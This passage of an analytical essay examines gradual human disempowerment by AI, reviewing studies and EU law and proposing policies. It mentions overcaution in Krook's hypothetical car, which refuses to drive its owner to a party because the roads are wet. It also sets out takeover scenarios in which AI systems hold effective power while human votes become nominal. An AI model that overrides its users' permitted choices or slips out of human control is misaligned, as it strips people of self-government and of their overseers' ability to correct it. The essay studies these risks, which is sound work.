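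Whittlestone also distinguishes income from power. A universal basic income would let people without jobs pay their bills, but it wouldn't give them power. It could also be less secure than a wage, because an employer pays for work it needs, whereas a basic income lasts only as long as those who control the state are willing to pay it. In version B the voters control the state, so they can protect their income. In version C they depend on the AI systems continuing to provide for them, which the test case assumes.

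### A monarch and a shareholder

People can lose influence without losing standing. A constitutional monarch has high standing but little power. British monarchs still approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708. A passive shareholder has some power despite having little standing. Nobody at the company knows her name or needs anything she does, but the directors have to count her vote, and she and the other shareholders can replace them.

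The citizens of version B are like shareholders in their own society, while those of version C are more like the monarch, because their approval is still part of the procedure but no longer affects the outcome. They might not notice any loss of respect, since the AI systems could always be polite to them and celebrate every election.

A loss of standing can cause disempowerment. Suppose the public comes to see human judges as slow and biased, so parliament makes an AI system's rulings final. The judges lose their power because people stopped respecting their judgement. In other cases, disempowerment causes the loss of standing. Dockworkers who can close a port are invited to meet the minister, but the invitations stop once the port is automated and they can no longer close it.

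People can lose standing without this causing or reflecting a decline in society's ability to govern itself. The radiologists whose patients cared more about the computer's opinion lost esteem, for example, but they kept the final say.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether restoring a group's standing could also restore its power. If the public regained its respect for human judges, parliament might bring back the right of appeal to them, but a medal for the dockworkers would not let them close the port. A survey that found falling respect for judges might therefore be an early warning that they will lose power, whereas the dockworkers had already lost theirs by the time the minister forgot about them.

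### Handing decisions to a machine that means well

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that humanity could lose its autonomy, or capacity for self-rule, even if AI always acted in its best interests. The argument has four assumptions:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and nothing could adequately compensate them for losing it.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
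3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves only leads to worse results.
4. Institutions will come to prefer AI decisions and will resist human ones.

People have already begun to hand over decisions to AI. Dating apps are testing systems that choose matches without swiping, and in one study Krook cites, 23.1% of students had used ChatGPT to draft assignments. This is often reasonable. An analysis of insurance claims found that Waymo's self-driving cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. But Krook imagines a future car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. The owner is safer but has lost the freedom to decide whether the party is worth the risk.

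Like Vallor, Krook expects people to lose skills they stop practising, including critical thinking and even the ability to care for others. Handing the next decision to an AI system would then be still more reasonable, because the system's advantage over people would grow even if the system didn't improve.

Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge appoints a guardian for someone deemed unable to manage their own affairs. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years in one, with her father in control. This is alarming because she couldn't simply end it, whereas someone who lets an app choose her dinner can delete the app. Delegation threatens humanity's future only if people can't take back control of their decisions, either because they have forgotten how to make them or because banks, courts and employers no longer accept a human's decision. Krook's fourth assumption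 is therefore crucial, and it is also the hardest to test today.

The first assumption is the most controversial. Krook defends it by recalling that slave owners in the American South claimed their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His testimony refutes the slave owners, but it doesn't settle how to judge people who voluntarily handed over their decisions and really are content. Someone could find their lives sad without agreeing that no reward could make up for the loss.

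If Krook is right, version B is less stable than it looks. Suppose every citizen asks an AI system how to vote and follows its advice. Officials count the votes correctly and the government obeys the result, so humans formally keep political control, but the AI system has in effect chosen the government. Version B lasts only if people keep making up their own minds, which no constitution can guarantee.

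### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far people already defer to AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit.

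The researchers looked for *situational disempowerment*, which has three forms: a person's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop reflecting their own values, or their actions go against those values. A single conversation rarely reveals a person's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, an AI system that confirms a user's suspicion of a government plot has severe potential to distort their view of reality, whether or not they end up believing in the plot.

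To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test against human raters, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. But the scale has only four levels, so a model could rate every severe case as moderate and still do well on this test.

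| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and complained that the words weren't really theirs.

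The researchers also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They couldn't identify the cause, but possible explanations include new models, a change in which users left ratings, and users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less often than average when there were signs, often including regret, that they had acted against their own values. People may therefore like having AI decide for them until they see the result, which is a problem for developers who train AI on what users like. In a separate test, Anthropic's standard method of predicting which answers people prefer neither discouraged disempowering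 answers nor strongly encouraged them.

The study is good evidence that some people already let AI make personal decisions in ways they later regret, but much weaker evidence about society as a whole. It covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so the 76 severe cases in every 100,000 conversations could come from 76 people or from a few who use Claude heavily. It also misses anyone who regretted taking Claude's advice but didn't return to say so.

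People can lose influence over society without being situationally disempowered. A citizen of version B, whom nobody needs, might still understand her situation perfectly, hold her own values and act on them. The same could be true in version C, where she might vote exactly as her values require and have no effect. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the situational kind they measured. They also don't count a lost skill as disempowering if people can still see the world accurately and act on their values, as when sailors use satellite navigation instead of the stars. But a society that forgets enough such skills may be unable to do without its machines.

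Competition at work is one way slow erosion could lead to an existential risk. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people working with AI will probably compete with people working without it. If those using AI are faster but their work reflects human values less faithfully, companies may still prefer them. Important work could then drift away from what people care about while humans are still doing some of it. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to compare work done with and without AI over several years, so conversation records from a single week aren't enough.

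### Influence today and the chance of losing it for good

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often treat as one. In human extinction, nobody is left alive. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people remain healthy and rich.

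| Outcome | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Irreversible collapse | No | No, provided the AI systems keep working | No, on the same condition |
| Permanent disempowerment | No | No, provided human control really lasts | Yes |

The condition about AI systems matters because people in version B have lost the skills to run society comfortably without them. If the systems all failed, a safe and prosperous society could collapse within months.

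Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to describe disempowerment. *H* is how much effective influence people have now, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). *Q* is the probability that people will avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that a dangerous process is under way. The chance of a permanent loss is therefore 1 − *Q*.

H and Q can move separately. In a country under military occupation, H might be 0.1, but if allies are about to liberate it, Q might be 0.9. In a democracy that still makes all its own decisions but is about to give AI systems permanent control of its army, courts and electricity, H might be 0.9 and Q only 0.2. The democracy would score far higher in a survey that asked people how much influence they had, even though its Q is much lower.

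These figures are illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't provide a scale for measuring H. They also point out that a low Q doesn't prove that people have permanently lost their influence. A country with a 20% chance of avoiding disaster might still avoid it. Heavy reliance on AI isn't enough to prove this either, because people may still be able to change the AI's goals or replace it. Someone who claims that humanity has permanently lost control must explain why there is no realistic way to regain it.

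A forecast that considers only disasters will miss slow disempowerment altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki add the two possibilities together:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q after the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q covers all three outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe and an 80% chance that humanity would then avoid all three. The first part of the sum is 10% × 20% = 2%. If there is also a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total is 7%. A forecaster who ignored the second part would miss most of the risk.

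A government can also lose real influence while keeping its formal authority. If it hands one decision after another to AI systems, it may lose the staff, knowledge and alternatives it would need to use its legal powers, even if each handover is reasonable. Version C could therefore begin without anyone breaking a law or noticing at the time.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios underestimate people's resistance. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that worsens the danger but hardly any that limits it. People have often resisted technology that threatened them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI.

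The example of the machine breakers is not very reassuring, since they did not stop mechanisation. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect. Later workers gained influence largely because factories still needed them, and AI might remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-enhanced security forces to be able to contain a revolt. However, people can resist before they become powerless. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be good at organising, and their employers still need most of them.

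It is also unclear which side people would take. In one study that Jedlička cites, children became attached within days to simple robots that couldn't speak. Adults who love an AI companion, or whose jobs depend on an AI company, may defend the systems that others want to restrict. Jedlička calls these defenders "AI-loyalists" and imagines them in conflict with a movement of people who have lost their work or their independence.

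Countries are likely to take different paths too. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's government keeps tight control of its economy, and the United States has mostly left AI companies alone. If just one large region kept its people in charge, humanity would not have lost its influence, and other regions might learn from it. If three regions each had an 80% chance of permanent disempowerment, and their fates were independent, the chance of all three being permanently disempowered would be about 51%. But their fates probably aren't independent, because a region that refuses to automate could fall behind economically or militarily, and all three may rely on similar AI systems.

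Jedlička suggests that the biggest disruption might come from people expecting AI to take over, before AI is powerful enough to cause that disruption itself. Just as a bank can fail merely because its customers expect it to, a society that expects an AI takeover may change course dramatically. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". It could make the prediction of disempowerment self-defeating by provoking people to prevent it.

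Resistance makes a smooth slide into version C less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the future safer. Jedlička acknowledges that a government that suppresses an uprising may entrench the existing order for decades or even permanently. A violent struggle over AI could also be the shock that an already fragile society can't survive, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Another objection is that people will still own the AI systems and vote for the governments that regulate them. This matters because shareholders and voters can be obeyed even when they aren't needed. But the humans who remain in control may be a very small group of owners. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* worried that people would delegate so much to tools from two companies that the companies' owners would gain the influence everyone else lost. Another expert feared that everyone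 would lose track of millions of AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody intended, in which case even the owners might have only nominal control.

Votes have a similar weakness, since they matter only if somebody carries out the result. Today a president who ignores an election needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and enough of them may refuse. AI systems could remove this protection by obeying whoever controls them. They could also strengthen it if people built them to reliably refuse illegal orders. Version B is possible only if people succeed at something like this.

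Jedlička finds some truth in the idea that societies may notice the problem and correct it, as they have corrected many others. But he warns of survivorship bias, since we can discuss past dangers only because humanity survived them. Some problems, including the effect of fossil fuels on the climate, became clear only after societies depended on the cause. Jedlička also concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt, and that people could permanently lose control even while living peacefully alongside AI.

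### Verdicts on versions B and C

Version C is an existential catastrophe because it meets Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment. Jedlička's objections are reasons to think version C is less likely, but they don't make it less serious if it happens. Someone who cares only about welfare could still disagree, but would have to be confident that people would stay comfortable even if no one could insist on it.

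Version B is not an existential catastrophe by the same standard, because people can still choose a different future in every respect except their own usefulness. Someone who thinks achievement makes up most of what is valuable may disagree. But a real society like this would face an existential *risk*. The test case assumes that humans keep control, whereas real people would have to keep it year after year, without being able to strike or withhold anything the state needed.

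Even a small annual risk would add up. If people had a 0.1% chance of permanently losing control each year, the chance would be about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. People could also lose control in a society that still needed them, but they would have more ways to win it back. The annual risk might also fall as people learned to supervise AI systems better. If it started at 0.1% and halved every ten years, the total risk would never exceed about 2%, however long version B lasted.

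## Whether slow erosion needs governance of its own

If people in version B kept halving their yearly risk of losing control, the total risk would stay small, but somebody would have to keep reducing it. Most AI rules require people to act when a model looks dangerous or something has gone wrong. In version B the models are safe and nothing has gone wrong, so it is unclear whose job it would be to reduce the risk.

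People who want slow losses treated separately may be asking for any of four things:

| Form of attention | What it might mean for lost roles | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A separate class | "Loss of needed roles" gets its own line in lists of risks | An agreed definition |
| Separate monitoring | A statistics office asks every year whether people feel needed | Surveys and access to data |
| Separate rules | Hospitals must keep some staff who can work without AI | A law and somebody to enforce it |
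| A separate body | An agency works only on this problem | Staff, powers and a budget |

A government can choose some of these without the others. For example, most governments keep detailed statistics on marriages and divorces, but few have an agency for keeping couples together.

The case for separate governance has four premises: rules that respond to incidents miss slow harm, the harm may be permanent by the time anyone sees it, no single developer causes it, and existing institutions don't cover it. Each premise could be true without justifying all four forms of attention.

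### Harm without an incident

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds reporting deadlines for developers that sign it. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15. The report must give the incident's start and end dates, the victims and the chain of events.

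Sarah Michele, the Welsh translator, would struggle to fill in such a report. Her work declined gradually, so there is no obvious start date, and the chain of events runs through many customers who each chose a cheaper service. The code does count serious harm to mental health, so a developer might have to report a breakdown that followed the loss of a career, but the report would leave out everyone who lost the same career and coped. The laws in California and New York would not cover even the breakdown, because their thresholds are for a single incident.

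Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call this problem "trajectory neglect", meaning that assessors underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. Slow harm has no dramatic moment to attract attention, and its cause is hard to establish. If a man becomes isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have isolated him, or he may have turned to it because he was lonely. Slow harm is also hard to measure, since researchers must decide what to count, when to start and how long to continue, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

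Social media had a similar problem. Moderators check posts for threats, abuse and falsehoods, but a feed of acceptable posts can still show a teenager only people who seem richer and happier than he is. Feedback also changes behaviour. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, users who received approval for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. In another, social media use was associated with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others, and little or no difference in the rest.

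Li and colleagues use this history as a guide to what researchers should measure, without assuming that AI has the same effects. The evidence on chatbots is mixed. In one study, three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic AI system, one that agreed too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social interactions. A four-week trial found no significant effects from the types of chatbot use that researchers assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy.

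These studies follow people who use AI, which seriously limits what they can show about standing and role. A translator can lose clients to a program she has never opened, and a radiologist can lose his patients' esteem because of what they read about AI. Even a complete record of the translator's and radiologist's own chatbot conversations would show neither loss, so researchers would have to follow the clients and patients as well.

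The first premise is therefore true, but it applies to only one type of rule. The European code also requires developers to assess risks before anything goes wrong, and a government can act on a trend without waiting for an incident, provided it is tracking the right trend.

### Seeing it in time

A hypothetical country has 9,000 surgeons, each of whom works for 30 years, and trains 300 new ones a year to replace those who retire. AI systems then become better at surgery than humans, and the medical schools stop training surgeons. Patients do well, no surgeon loses a job, and unemployment doesn't rise. After 20 years, 3,000 surgeons remain, all within ten years of retirement. After 30 years there are none, and nobody can teach the skill from experience.

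A health ministry that counted trainee surgeons would see the number fall from 300 to zero in the first year, when thousands of surgeons could still teach and the loss could be reversed. If it tracked only patient deaths and unemployment, it would notice nothing until the last surgeons had gone and the loss was permanent.

Counting trainees is easier than knowing when to worry about the numbers. Typists and lamplighters also stopped training successors, and few people regret it. A government that treated every shrinking trade as an emergency would waste a lot of money and keep people in jobs that nobody would miss. A government would need some idea of which skills a society must retain to run itself, and surgery is a stronger candidate than typing.

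A loss of standing is harder to notice early. Public respect has no measure equivalent to a count of trainees, and the first sign may be a change in the law, such as a parliament making an AI system's rulings final. Researchers could ask people in surveys whose judgement they trust, but trust in human judges might fall because the judges had become worse. The second premise is therefore a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker one for restricting the use of AI before anyone knows what the figures mean.

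### A harm with thousands of causes

If 12 companies sold equally good translation software and a court ordered one of them to stop, its customers would switch to the other 11 within a week, and translators would get no work back. Each of the 12 could truthfully say that its product alone made no difference.

This makes it difficult to hold any developer liable, but others can still act. Employers decide whether to keep human staff, professional bodies decide what their members must be able to do, and governments set taxes and working hours. Pollution also has many sources, and governments still regulate it. So the third premise is an argument against relying only on developers, but it doesn't by itself justify a new institution.

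If companies were already dealing with these harms, new rules might be unnecessary. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, made up of the 100 largest and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They used an AI model to search for passages in which a company acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository, and people checked every classification.

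| Risk | 100 largest companies that acknowledge it | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |

The 25% makes devalued creativity one of the five most acknowledged risks, but it may overstate companies' concern for workers. The category is the repository's class for devalued effort under a shorter name, and it includes the copying of creative work. A film studio that warned investors about AI imitations of its characters could therefore count, even if it planned to replace its own animators. The rate was 67% among companies in sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to this risk, compared with 17% in moderately vulnerable ones. Saeri and colleagues note that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. On that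 pattern, a studio would be more likely to report lost royalties than an animator's lost purpose.

All four companies that acknowledged a loss of human agency were in the information sector. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI might concentrate power, which experts rated among the most severe risks.

A company may also acknowledge a risk without acting on it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure was for, so these documents don't show how many companies are doing anything about lost agency or devalued effort. Companies may also be doing a lot that they don't disclose, and the sample leaves out important developers that are not publicly listed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

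Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. They cite climate reporting as a precedent. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. The comparison is promising, but emissions have a standard unit of measurement, and a company told to report "loss of human agency" could comply with vague statements. Requiring it to report how many trainees it hires, or how many of its decisions a person can overturn, would be more useful.

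### What existing law covers

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk seems, at first, broad enough to include all three versions of the test case. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the European market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If everyone in Europe lost every role in which others needed them, society as a whole would surely be affected.

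A risk meets the definition only if it is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If last year's cheap model translates well enough to put translators out of work, their loss isn't specific to the newest models. Version B, a world in which AI does every job better than people, would probably need very advanced models, so it has a better chance of meeting the definition than the job losses that lead to it. The law would then apply only after those losses had happened.

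The examples in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and threats to economic security, but not lost standing or purpose. The list is explicitly incomplete.

The code of practice sets out how developers should apply the definition. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four specified risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, and are also expected to identify others. The code lists five broad types for them to consider, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, with examples such as economic security and the concentration of power.

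Earlier drafts gave these wider harms a weaker position. Civil society groups complained in a joint letter, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), that the third draft mentioned fundamental rights only for information. The final code makes fundamental rights one of the five types, but a developer still has much more discretion over them than over cyberattacks.

The code also lists six traits that contribute to a systemic risk. Version B has at least three of them: it grows with the models' capabilities, it grows with their reach, and its result is hard or impossible to reverse. It arguably has a fourth, because losing needed roles could set off a loss of control. But it does not have "high velocity", the code's term for a risk's ability to materialise faster than people can respond. A slow loss therefore looks less urgent under the code, as it did under the scoring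 rule that discounted gradual harm.

Version C has a stronger claim, since loss of control is one of the four specified risks. The code defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But a developer could show that it can still shut down its own model even if society could no longer manage without such models, and testing one product at a time would not reveal that dependence.

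Europe has a second instrument that mentions dignity by name. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI. Article 7, in the chapter on general principles, is titled "Human dignity and individual autonomy" (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report*, 2024). The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and eight other countries signed the treaty on 5 September 2024 (European Commission, 2025).

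The treaty binds states, which must decide what respect for dignity requires in practice. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis, argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards. That could help the woman whose application for a flat an algorithm rejected, because a court could read existing rights in the light of Article 7. It would do less for a translator who keeps her full income but whom customers no longer need, because her dignity is intact and no principle of autonomy creates demand for her work.

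The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same gap. It protects the right to engage in work and to pursue a freely chosen occupation. Version B doesn't violate this right, because anyone may still practise medicine if they can find a patient who prefers them to the machine.

Labour law deals more directly with lost jobs. EU employers who plan collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid or reduce them, and larger American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Both rules apply only when an employer dismisses people, but slow erosion may happen largely through jobs that companies never advertise. The rules don't cover a freelance translator whose agency stops sending her work, or a student whom no firm ever hires.

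In the United States, three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but skill at translation alone would not make a model dangerous in this sense. One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such limits could give workers more time to adapt, but only as a side effect of a law aimed at other dangers.

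| Source of law | Dignity | Standing | Needed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Partly, through fundamental rights | No direct protection | Only if a developer identifies their loss as a systemic risk |
| Council of Europe treaty | Yes, as a principle for states | Indirectly, through equal respect | No |
| Labour law | Partly, through fair treatment at work | Little | Can delay dismissals |
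| US frontier bills | Not directly | No | Only by slowing AI development |

The fourth premise is too sweeping, since dignity has some legal protection and labour law slows the loss of some roles. It is largely right about standing, and about roles that disappear without anyone being dismissed. European regulators could fill part of this gap without a new agency by reading the AI Act more broadly and asking developers to treat the loss of human roles as a possible harm to society as a whole.

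### Vague, meddlesome and unnecessary

A rule needs a test that people can pass or fail. If a law forbade companies to "erode human standing", a developer could not know in advance whether an excellent diagnostic program was legal. Courts do apply vague terms such as "reasonable care", but they have centuries of cases to draw on. Rueda and colleagues advise naming the specific harm behind a complaint about dignity, and this matters even more in law, where a mistake can lead to a fine. This is a strong objection to a general ban, but it has little force against counting trainees.

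Separate governance might also be paternalistic. Some people find meaning in work, others in prayer, gardening or their children, and a liberal government normally leaves that choice to them. An agency for human purpose would have to favour some sources of meaning over others, and might end up subsidising those its officials preferred.

One reply is that people themselves are asking for protection. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) argues that many people fear AI will make them unnecessary, and that promising to cure disease doesn't address this fear. The essay cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% worried that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. In another poll, Americans overwhelmingly preferred creating good-paying jobs to direct income support.

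Teslo takes these results as evidence that people want more than money. They may also want a reliable income and doubt that a government would keep paying one. Most workers in Jacobs's survey would give up their jobs for a guaranteed income, but a fifth refused even the highest offer, so officials didn't invent the desire to keep working. Policies that widen people's choices, such as a right to ask for a human decision, avoid most of the paternalism of policies that restrict them, such as forbidding patients to use an AI doctor so that human doctors can feel useful.

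People may also adapt. Few office workers today miss the status that good handwriting once gave a clerk. A child born into version B might find it as odd to want a hospital to need them as we would find it to want a blacksmith to need us. If so, a large programme to preserve roles in which people are needed would protect one generation's preferences to the detriment of the next.

Adaptation answers the worry about unhappiness quite well, but it does not protect people's bargaining power. Losing that power could turn version B into version C even if people were content, and people who have adapted may be less likely to notice the loss. So even someone convinced that people will be happy has a reason to monitor how much influence they have.

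### Taking effort from deadlier risks

An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people within months, and a regulator that moves 20 of its 100 staff to study lost purpose may weaken its work on preventing one. This objection is strongest against a new body that would draw on the same budget and experts. It is weaker against monitoring, because the people who design labour surveys are mostly not the people who test models for dangerous knowledge of biology.

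Critics more often make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant read five headlines about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias, or benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

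Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read them rated the harms' impact 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

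This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction theory. It doesn't settle the matter for governance, because a person reading five headlines can worry about two things at once, but a ministry has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and economic harms less visible.

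The experiments also leave open whether attention to slow erosion would reduce concern about extinction. Such attention might even help. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate such a distant event to their own lives. They say concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as disrupted employment, damaged relationships and poor mental health. A voter who came to care about AI regulation because of her job might then support a regulator that also tested for pandemic risks. Three of the four researchers work for organisations that try to influence AI policy or public opinion, and the fourth for a campaigning agency, so independent replication would be valuable.

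In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, not only research on future catastrophes. Present harms and future catastrophes often have the same technical causes. For example, a language model can write both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of harms that researchers already study. A strict boundary between the two would exclude useful experts from political discussions and let companies talk about safety while resisting effective rules on present harm.

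They also answer the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority. Work on catastrophes will still come first if it reduces harm more effectively than other work, but it will not get priority automatically.

This is fair, but it assumes that somebody can compare the harms. The Delphi study's severity scale showed that there is no agreed way to weigh a million lost roles against a thousand deaths. A committee asked to rank projects "on merit" may therefore favour those whose results it can count. Projects on slow erosion could lose every round, even if the problem mattered a great deal. A modest reserved budget would prevent this, much as some research funders set money aside for subjects that rarely win open competitions.

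Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude some questions from AI safety. They say questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and they put work on promoting human flourishing outside the field. Version C might therefore fall outside AI safety, because nobody in it is hurt and the main complaint is that people no longer rule themselves. Version B's lost purpose might also fall outside, unless it counts as a harm.

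Their argument supports giving slow erosion its own class and monitoring, but not its own agency. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and a separate agency for purpose and standing would repeat that division in government. Other regulators could also easily send it every problem they didn't want. A small unit within an existing AI regulator, working with the national statistics office, would avoid some of these problems and cost less.

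### Four proposals

Policies against slow erosion protect different things, so a policy that works well for one loss may do little for another.

| Proposal | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of influence and standing | Nothing directly, but it gives warning of lost standing and roles | Surveys and some privacy |
| Roles reserved for people | Roles, and sometimes standing | Worse or more expensive results |
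| A right to a human decision | Dignity, and the standing of the person judged | Staff and delay |
| Shorter working time | Roles | Lower pay or higher labour costs |

*Indicators* would show whether people still have influence and whether others still need them. A government could publish the share of its revenue that comes from wages, the number of trainees in essential professions and people's answers to the three Ikigai-9 statements about other people. It could also run a hospital without AI for a day each year to see whether the staff still know how to work without it.

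Some indicators are easy to misread. If officials overrule 50 of every 1,000 AI recommendations one year and only five a decade later, the AI may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. To find out, a ministry could insert 20 deliberate errors into the recommendations and count how many the officials catch, making sure none reaches a real applicant. It should not set a target for overruling, since officials could meet it by rejecting good advice.

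Monitoring individuals would be more dangerous than surveying the population. Li and colleagues warn that detecting a harmful pattern may require sensitive histories, and that safety must not justify unlimited surveillance. They recommend consent, limited data collection and secure access. A yearly anonymous survey would reveal less about each person than a record of their conversations, but it would still show whether people across a country were feeling less needed.

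*Reserved roles* that make people needed, in the sense used here, deserve different treatment from those that only give them pay. New Jersey, for example, doesn't let drivers pump their own petrol, so attendants do it. Most drivers could manage without attendants, so the law gives attendants pay without making them needed. If AI could do every job, many reserved roles would be like this, and the people in them would know they weren't needed.

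Reserving the role of judge or member of parliament for humans is different, because it also matters who holds the authority. Suppose human judges decide 8% of cases wrongly and an AI system only 5%. With 100,000 cases a year, keeping the humans means 3,000 more wrong decisions a year, which seriously harms the people on the losing side. But it also keeps power with people whom others can question, remove and replace. A country might sensibly let AI decide parking fines and keep humans for constitutional cases, where a loss of control would matter most. Reserving some posts for human doctors and engineers could also be justified, because it would preserve skills that the country might need again.

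*A right to a human decision* would help the woman who applied for the flat. EU data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant, fully automated decisions. The AI Act adds duties of human oversight for high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that a reform postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes credit and hiring.

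The staff needed for human review depends on how thorough each review is. If an agency makes a million automated decisions a year, 5% of applicants appeal and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 25,000 hours, or about 16 full-time staff. At three minutes each, fewer than two people could do them, but they would probably approve whatever the machine decided. A serious right to review would give reviewers time, access to the file and the power to overrule. It would also create some needed work, though 16 jobs per million decisions won't replace many careers.

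*Shorter working time* shares the remaining work among more people. If AI takes over a fifth of the work at a firm where 100 employees each work 40 hours a week, 3,200 hours remain. The firm could dismiss 20 people or keep all 100 for 32 hours each. The second choice protects everyone's role and gives them an extra free day, but at the same hourly rate their pay falls by a fifth. To keep their weekly pay the same, the firm would have to raise the hourly rate by 25%, which gives it a stronger reason to automate the remaining work.

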